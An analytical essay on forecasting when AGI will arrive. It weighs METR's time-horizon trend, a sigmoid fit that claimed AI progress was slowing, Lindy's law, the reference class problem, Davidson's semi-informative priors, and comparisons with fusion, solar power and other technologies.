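The dates forecast for AGI don't show a receding horizon. In 2011 Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, which is still in the future. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus mocks another DeepMind founder for giving two timelines within a few months. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036, and later that year he said 2030, give or take a year. The two ranges barely overlap, but his forecast moved earlier, unlike those of the fusion programme.

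*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that expert forecasts have shifted substantially in five years, from mid-century towards the near term. In one series of surveys, the estimated date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

AGI forecasts haven't always moved in the same direction. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin describes how they shortened early that year, after the first models trained to reason step by step appeared, then lengthened in the second half until they were longer than before those models. Mood seems to affect these dates a good deal. Even a date that keeps coming closer can be wrong, because forecasters may be copying one another. But the claim that AGI is always the same distance away describes the predictions of some of its promoters, not the forecasts as a whole.

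### The solar chart and the flattening curve

The solar argument appears most fully in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published in May 2026. He was responding to people who answer steep graphs of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-curves. He agrees, but argues that the flattening need not start when someone draws the graph.

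He offers three embarrassing examples. United Nations demographers kept projecting that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries the rates kept falling. The International Energy Agency kept projecting that solar installations would stop growing. The most embarrassing, in his view, is a paper in which three University of Pennsylvania researchers argued in February 2026 that AI progress was already slowing.

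Physical limits do little to support the slogan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites a calculation that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months beyond 2250, and a looser one that allows about 600 years. Limits that distant don't help predict the next ten years. Money, data or ideas could run out much sooner, though. Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for the next one.

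The data in the February paper came from METR, whose measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR gives models tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour task. METR plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The points fell close to a straight line, which means horizons had grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR predicted that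 within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading models. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The sigmoid fitted better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

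That comparison favours the sigmoid for reasons unrelated to AI. The sigmoid has three adjustable parameters and METR's line has two. Ge and colleagues also measured the error in the horizons themselves, which they had fitted their curve to minimise, while METR had fitted its line to minimise the error in the logarithms of the horizons. When error is measured in the horizons themselves, missing a recent model by half an hour counts heavily, but getting GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds wrong by a factor of ten counts for almost nothing. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

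They also built a second model, with more theory behind it, that treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from the later technique of training models to reason. Each ability follows its own sigmoid. They proved that the product of several staggered sigmoids keeps growing rapidly until the last one levels off, so a run of separate breakthroughs can look like one smooth exponential. They dated the inflection for basic ability to November 2024 and for reasoning to June 2026. The resulting curve stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

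Alexander's airspeed graph has the same structure, with a new engine taking over as the old one reaches its limit. So his disagreement with Ge and colleagues is mainly about whether another breakthrough will arrive in time, and neither a curve nor a chart of solar panels can settle that. Ge and colleagues leave the question to specialists and call continued exponential growth plausible. In their preprint, they asked a question and offered "a competing hypothesis", but the position-paper version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

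### What later models scored

A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling implied by the first curve can be checked. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection, a horizon of 214 minutes. A sigmoid through that point would have a ceiling of at most about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the preprint and had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours.

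These results also exceeded METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025 would have grown to about six and a half hours by February 2026, but Opus 4.6's horizon was nearly twice that. The January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, less than half the long-run figure, though later estimates are closer to four months. The second model of Ge and colleagues follows METR's old line until July, so it was also too low in February, before the flattening it predicts was due to begin.

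It is hard to say whether that flattening has happened, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's present tasks, as METR warned in May 2026. Few of those tasks take longer than a working day or two, so they can't distinguish a model that would succeed at a week's work from one that wouldn't. The figures for recent models are also uncertain. In March METR corrected a modelling assumption and cut some of them by up to 20 per cent. An error of that size matters little to the overall trend, in which the figures double every few months, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to detect the start of a flattening.

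The horizon also covers only self-contained technical tasks. A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on such tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, not that it can replace that person for 12 hours.

Alexander quickly won the argument about the first curve. He overstates his opponents' claim, since they said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast. But they did write that the inflection point "has already passed", which was wrong by their own method.

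### How long a mysterious trend should last

Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what drives it, rather than simply extending the line. An epidemiologist, for example, can forecast an outbreak from how fast it spreads and how many people are left to infect. When nobody understands the process, Alexander recommends using Lindy's law and expecting the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

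He illustrates this with two geysers, one marked as having last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else should expect a long wait at the first and a short one at the second. The reasoning depends on the visitor arriving at a random moment in the cycle, which gives an even chance of arriving in the first half, when the remaining wait is longer than the time already passed.

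Under the same assumption, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *b*) chance of lasting at least another *b*. Alexander dates the present era of AI progress to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is therefore 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent, and there is an even chance that it lasts until 2033 or later. He says it will last seven more years "on average", but seven is the median. The formula's average is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long.

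The 22 per cent depends on the start date, which the rule does not determine. Alexander also mentions 2017, which would give 18 per cent. But METR's table suggests that the pace increased around 2024. If the faster trend is the relevant one, it was about two and a half years old when he wrote, and the chance that it ends within two years is about 45 per cent.

The rule can also support the other side. Researchers have been trying to build general AI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and for 70 years they have failed. If that failure is the trend, the rule gives a 10/80 chance, or one in eight, that it ends within ten years. The same rule gives fusion, which has missed forecasts since Bhabha's in 1955, a one in four chance of producing commercial power by 2050. Alexander could fairly reply that the rule is for people with no other information, and that AI's rapid progress is relevant evidence,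 but he would then be arguing from the details of the case instead of the rule.

Solar is a small test of the rule. Its rapid growth began around 1990, so the trend was about 27 years old when Hoekstra posted his chart in 2017. The rule gave it a 25 per cent chance of ending by 2026. The International Energy Agency's scenarios showed growth ending immediately, so the rule was a much better guide here.

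Growth in solar installations had already slowed sharply in both 2024 and 2025 when Alexander wrote in May 2026 that the amount of solar power deployed grows at the same rate every year. By November, forecasters expected less solar to be installed in 2026 than in 2025. At the start of 2026, the rule would have put the chance of the trend ending within twelve months at about 3 per cent.

One slump doesn't refute a rule that allows for unlikely events, and installations may start growing again, as some forecasters expect. The slump is better evidence for Alexander's other piece of advice, because China's change to solar pricing gave anyone who followed policy there a specific reason to expect a fall. It also weakens the assumption of a random visitor, because people write essays about a trend when it is most impressive, which for some trends will be near the end. A proper test would need a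 set of trends chosen by someone who didn't know how long they had lasted.

### A goal and a trend

The fusion and solar arguments often don't rebut each other because they concern different questions. Fusion's critics ask when engineers will reach a defined goal, a power station that sells electricity. Hoekstra's chart is about whether a measured quantity will keep growing. A person could accept both lessons and expect METR's curve to keep rising for years without any AI system deserving to be called AGI.

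Each technology also has a record on the other question, which its users tend to leave out.

| | Measured trend | Defined goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | performance doubled every 1.8 years from 1970 to 2000, then stalled | commercial power, still not reached |
| Solar | installations grew for decades, then fell in 2026 | the US cost target for 1986, reached about 24 years late |
| AI | time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019, recently faster | AGI, with no agreed definition |

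In 1995 a fusion physicist could have drawn a chart of fusion progress at least as impressive as METR's chart of AI progress. The trend was then 25 years old, and it ended within five years, an outcome to which Lindy's law would have given a 17 per cent chance. Even if the trend had continued, the physicist could not have forecast a power station from it without knowing how much performance one required, which fusion researchers at least did know, and whether engineers could solve the other problems, such as finding materials that survive the neutrons.

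AI researchers don't know what task horizon would amount to AGI. METR's prediction about month-long tasks comes closest to connecting the trend to AGI, because it specifies a task length. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach that length around the middle of 2027 if it doubled every four months, or in the spring of 2028 if it doubled every seven. Both dates are well within METR's five years. Whether a system that finishes half of such tasks counts as AGI depends on the definition.

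Marcus objects to the trend as well as to the goal. According to R&D World, he says the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, are only empirical regularities, like Moore's law, and have begun to fade. Since this is a claim about a trend, the fusion joke doesn't support it. METR's figures for 2026 count against it only indirectly, because time horizons can lengthen through better training methods even if added size helps less than it used to.

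The genome project and the COVID-19 vaccines seem to come up less often as comparisons for AI, although both arrived ahead of forecast. Kurzweil's remark about the genome is the clearest example of such a comparison. Alexander doesn't mention either, and neither do Epoch AI's futurists, who chose rockets and satellites. The DeepMind paper uses an older example from 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. DeepMind's researchers conclude only that forecasts of technology deserve wide uncertainty, and a single selected example can't support much more than that.

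The vaccines would be an awkward analogy for either side, because no trend led up to them and they depended on a few trials that could each have failed. The genome project fits the solar side better. Unlike solar and AI, it had a trend and a goal in the same units, so anyone could divide the number of DNA letters sequenced by three billion to see how much of the project was done.

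## How to choose a reference class without choosing the answer

Nobody has a method for finding the one correct reference class for AGI, but some rules make it harder to choose a class because it gives the answer you prefer. By those rules, the arguments from fusion and solar power are both selective.

### One case, many classes

Every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and nothing in the frequencies shows which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption. Even if both figures are true, John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, can't tell from them whether to go.

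The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For John Smith, that would be Englishmen with consumption who moved to Madeira, if anyone had counted enough of them. But we can always add another detail, such as his age or how ill he is, and two narrow classes can give different answers just as two broad ones do. The rule fails sooner for AGI, because any class narrow enough to fit it closely has no finished cases.

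Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem arises even for people who don't think probabilities are frequencies. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still needs a reason to base that belief on one class rather than another. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) agrees, and describes the real question as which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs.

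The problem is easier for people who make many predictions. An insurer can try several ways of grouping its customers and keep the one that predicted claims best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem in such settings but can't solve it for an individual case. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters can't test their reference class this way.

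### What three examples prove

Suppose someone searches 100 independent projects for ones that finished on time and on budget, and each had an 8.5 per cent chance of doing so, the rate in Flyvbjerg's database. The chance of finding at least three is

1 − 0.915¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.085 × 0.915⁹⁹ − 4,950 × 0.085² × 0.915⁹⁸ ≈ 0.99.

If half of all projects succeeded, the chance of finding three successes would be almost exactly 100 per cent. Naming three successes is therefore almost no evidence of whether success is rare or common.

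The same is true of failures. If only 8.5 per cent of projects failed, a critic could still find three failures 99 per cent of the time. At the real failure rate, the critic would have about 90 to choose from.

People cite the genome project, solar power and the COVID-19 vaccines because they came early. This is selecting on the outcome, so these three successes are not strong evidence that the true success rate is well above 8.5 per cent. They would be if someone had drawn them at random, because at a rate of 8.5 per cent the chance that three random projects all met their targets is 0.085³, or about 1 in 1,600.

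### How weights move a forecast

An obvious compromise is to average several classes. Suppose AGI belongs to three, with these invented chances of arrival within ten years:

- 5 per cent for technologies with decades of missed dates
- 20 per cent for technologies that a large research field is trying to build
- 60 per cent for technologies on a fast, measured trend

The combined forecast depends on how much weight each class gets.

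| Weight on the 5% class | Weight on the 20% class | Weight on the 60% class | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 13.5% |
| one third | one third | one third | 28% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 46.5% |

A sceptic and an optimist who agree on all the frequencies can still reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than three. But averaging stops either of them from ignoring a class, and it keeps the estimate between 5 and 60 per cent.

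The past failure to build AGI can be used to adjust the weights. If the 60 per cent class had applied since 1956, the chance of seven decades without AGI would be 0.4⁷, or about 1 in 600. For the other two classes it would be 70 and 21 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting weight by the matching chance and rescales the results to add up to one. If the weights start equal, they become 77 and 23 per cent for those two classes and 0.2 per cent for the 60 per cent class. The combined forecast falls from 28 to about 9 per cent.

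An optimist would object that the fast trend began only in 2019, so its class has gone seven years without success, not seventy. Counting from 2019 raises the forecast back to 27 per cent. The start date is as open to dispute as the weights were.

### Rules for choosing

One remedy is to write down the rule for membership before looking at how the members turned out. This works well for roads and railways but is harder for famous technologies, because forecasters already know that fusion is late and solar is cheap. They can partly avoid this problem by using a list that somebody else wrote before the outcomes were known, such as the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener named in 1967.

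Fixing a rule in advance still leaves open which rule to choose. One reasonable rule would include every technology whose developers publicly promised a date. That class contains fusion, the solar cost target for 1986 and Operation Warp Speed's 300 million doses, which were all late, and the genome project, which was early. Another would include every technology for which outsiders published dated forecasts. That class contains the COVID-19 vaccines and the solar costs of the 2010s, which both beat the forecasts, and the hundreds of predictions in Mullins's sample, most of which failed. AI belongs to both classes. But anyone who adopts the first rule has to count the genome project as well as fusion, and most arguments about AI are less strict than that.

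Yudkowsky's test for distant comparisons is whether the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. If it does, he calls the argument an analogy and says the good reputation of reference class forecasting shouldn't count in its favor. A class of fusion and quantum computing probably fails this test for AI, because both are attempts to control a delicate physical state in a machine, while AI is software.

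The three early arrivals have the opposite problem. A solar panel, a vaccine and a DNA sequence have so little in common that AI may differ from them no more than they differ from each other. If so, the class passes the test only because its members are so varied. The test needs a second condition, that the members resemble each other enough for their average to be meaningful, and people would still have to agree on how to measure resemblance.

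In 2021 Kokotajlo, who was later lead author on *AI 2027*, recommended instead that people drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they are using. He had noticed people using "outside view" for at least eight things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He roughly guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

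Yudkowsky predicted that people who took Kokotajlo's advice to name their forecasting method would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". He may be right, but readers could then at least ask which class was used and why. In Kokotajlo's terms, the joke about fusion is an analogy, and METR's line through time horizons is trend extrapolation. Naming the method shows when a forecast is relying on the credibility of a method it didn't use, but it doesn't settle which reference class is appropriate.

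### Davidson's four classes

The fullest attempt to forecast AGI from several reference classes is Davidson's report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which Open Philanthropy published in March 2021. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learns each year only how much effort and computing power has gone into AI research, and that AGI has not yet arrived. He asked what probability this person should assign to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

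He started from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives the next year a 1 in 66 chance and the whole period to 2036 a 20 per cent chance. But it would also have given AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten years. Davidson thought this absurd for an ambitious project, so he used a more general formula:

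E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here E(p) is the chance that the next trial succeeds, 1/N is the chance that the first trial would have succeeded, and *n* is the number of failures so far. The last term, *v*, sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate, so each failure matters less when *v* is larger. Davidson preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and *v* is 1.

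If N is 300 and *v* is 1, the chance for the year after 64 failures is 1 in 364. The chance of getting through all 16 years to 2036 without AGI is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

which leaves a 4.2 per cent chance of AGI. With an N of 50 it would be 12 per cent, and with an N of 1,000 it would be 1.5 per cent. N matters more than anything else in the formula, and Davidson estimated it from four reference classes.

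| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; conservatively 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | most |
| High-impact technology that such a field was trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | weakly |
| Technology that transforms work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
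| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

The conjectures had the best data but the least in common with AGI. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak. He favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 2020 the same weight as 1960, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. He also tried counting each 1 per cent increase in total research effort as a trial, which gave a central estimate of about 8 per cent, and each 1 per cent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, which gave about 15 per cent. After combining all three methods and allowing a 10 per cent initial chance that AGI is impossible, he put the chance of AGI at about 8 per cent by 2036 (plausible range 1 to 18 per cent) and 20 per cent by 2100.

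### Where the judgement went

Davidson was unusually open about his choices, so it is easy to see where they affected the result. According to the *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he deliberately used some reference classes that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. This guards against a one-sided list, but it also means he picked classes partly for the answers they gave, so a middling forecast is to be expected.

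Davidson's most important class has a similar weakness. He supported it with 11 examples of scientific fields that had achieved major goals, in a median time of 75 years. Because he listed only successes, the examples can't supply a success rate. He acknowledged this selection bias, and his conservative estimate gives AGI only a 25 per cent chance within a century of effort. But he had no count of the fields that failed, so the size of that correction is a guess. His supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, counts a technology as feasible if many experts think it possible eventually and a reasonable share think it possible within decades. Fusion easily passes that test, and an HIV vaccine passed it in 1984.

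Hájek was one of the report's reviewers. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, cheaply turning lead into gold and flying to the Moon. Another used the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version, as from Charles Babbage's designs to Alan Turing's computers. Davidson wasn't sure what numbers these classes would give.

Hanson complained in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) that readers of such papers have to search for key assumptions scattered through the text. One of the academic reviewers objected to using a single probability, because a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get 50 per cent. Davidson's ranges partly meet this objection.

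A harsher critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the method, called it "useless". He saw no sense in speaking of a "first trial" of AGI with a definite chance of success. Davidson defends the trials as a device for spreading probability over time. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps, and after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of the simple model's. This answers the objection to trials reasonably well, but it doesn't address the objection that 1/300 is a rough number, which Davidson conceded.

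A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested applying the same prior to other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading or treatments that extend life faster than people age. Davidson's second class is a version of this check, which is a good one. If researchers are pursuing ten such technologies and each has a 1 in 300 chance a year, about one should arrive every 30 years, which isn't obviously wrong, but at 1 in 50 one would arrive every five years, which is obviously too often.

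In another comment on the report, a reader argued that more people wonder about AI timelines as AGI approaches, so anyone asking when AGI will arrive is probably asking shortly before it does. Fusion researchers could have reasoned the same way in the mid-1970s, when their field was growing fast.

### The forecast five years later

Nobody can check the 8 per cent estimate until 2036, ten years from now, but one of its assumptions has already failed. Davidson's conservative case for computing power was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that, so the industry passed the figure about 13 years early. In Davidson's formula, faster growth means more chances for AGI by 2036 but also more failures already on record.

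The version that counts calendar years has hardly changed. Six more years without AGI lower the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, and the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6 per cent. The abilities AI models have gained since 2021 don't affect the calculation, because it records only whether AGI has arrived. Davidson listed this as a weakness and meant his figure as a starting point for people to update.

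Experts seem to have updated a great deal. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 gave AGI an 80 per cent chance before 2100, against Davidson's 20 per cent. The definitions differ, and Davidson's is if anything stricter, but that hardly explains so wide a gap. Most of it must come from evidence about AI itself or from enthusiasm about AI, and we can't use the reference classes to tell which. Davidson has moved on to questions about causes. His page at Forethought, the research group where he now works, lists a recent article arguing that a shortage of data will slow an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress, but won't prevent it.

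### Is citing fusion selective?

When fusion's critics group it with "technologies that are always decades away," they are choosing on the outcome, because a technology leaves that class as soon as it works. Electric rocket engines once belonged to it, but nobody counts them now. The class has a success rate of zero by definition, however many late technologies eventually arrive.

Adding quantum computing doesn't help much, because its best-known target dates haven't passed yet. It is also hard to write a rule that includes fusion and quantum computing but excludes the inconvenient cases. For example, "large research programmes whose leaders named a date" also includes the genome project.

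The list of early arrivals is selective in the same way. A rule that includes the COVID-19 vaccines, such as "vaccines that governments made an urgent priority", also includes the HIV vaccine. A rule that includes solar because it is a subsidised energy technology also includes fission. Starting solar's record in 2000 leaves out an earlier cost target that it missed by 24 years.

In roughly one in ten dated long-range forecasts, the technology arrived clearly early, and in about half it arrived late or failed. Fusion is therefore an example of a more common outcome than solar, though an extreme one. But we know how common each outcome is from the collected forecasts, and fusion adds nothing to them, so citing fusion is as poor evidence for a probability as citing solar.

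The solar and fusion analogies have a better defence. An analogy can show how something happens without implying that it happens often, and one case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Solar shows that a steep trend doesn't have to flatten as soon as a forecaster plots it, and fusion shows that decades of measured progress don't guarantee a product.

This defence works only if the person using the analogy names the mechanism and shows that AI shares it. In solar, falling costs and growing deployment reinforced each other. AI has something similar if better models bring in revenue that pays for better models. Fusion's progress stalled when each step needed a larger machine than any one country would buy. AI may have that mechanism as well. Davidson notes that spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, and no industry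 can keep that up for long. Which mechanism prevails depends on how AI companies' revenue compares with their costs.

AI also shares features with both the technologies that arrived early and those that arrived late. The answers depend on whether the goal is a high score on set tasks or AGI.

| Feature | High scores on set tasks | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Small, repeated units | partly: chips and copies of a model, but not the largest training runs | the same |
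| A method that already worked | yes | disputed |
| Generous funding | yes | yes |
| Competition | yes | yes |
| A milestone fixed in advance | yes | no agreed one |
| Cautious outside forecasters | often | some |
| A long record of missed dates | some, such as chess | yes, since Simon's forecast for 1985 |

The row on whether a method already worked probably matters most, because it best separated the five technologies, but people disagree about how to fill it in for AGI. Optimists think present methods will reach AGI with more computing power and refinement, just as existing DNA sequencing methods were enough to read most of the genome. Sceptics expect a problem that present methods can't solve, like the genome's long repeats, which the same sequencing machines could not read.
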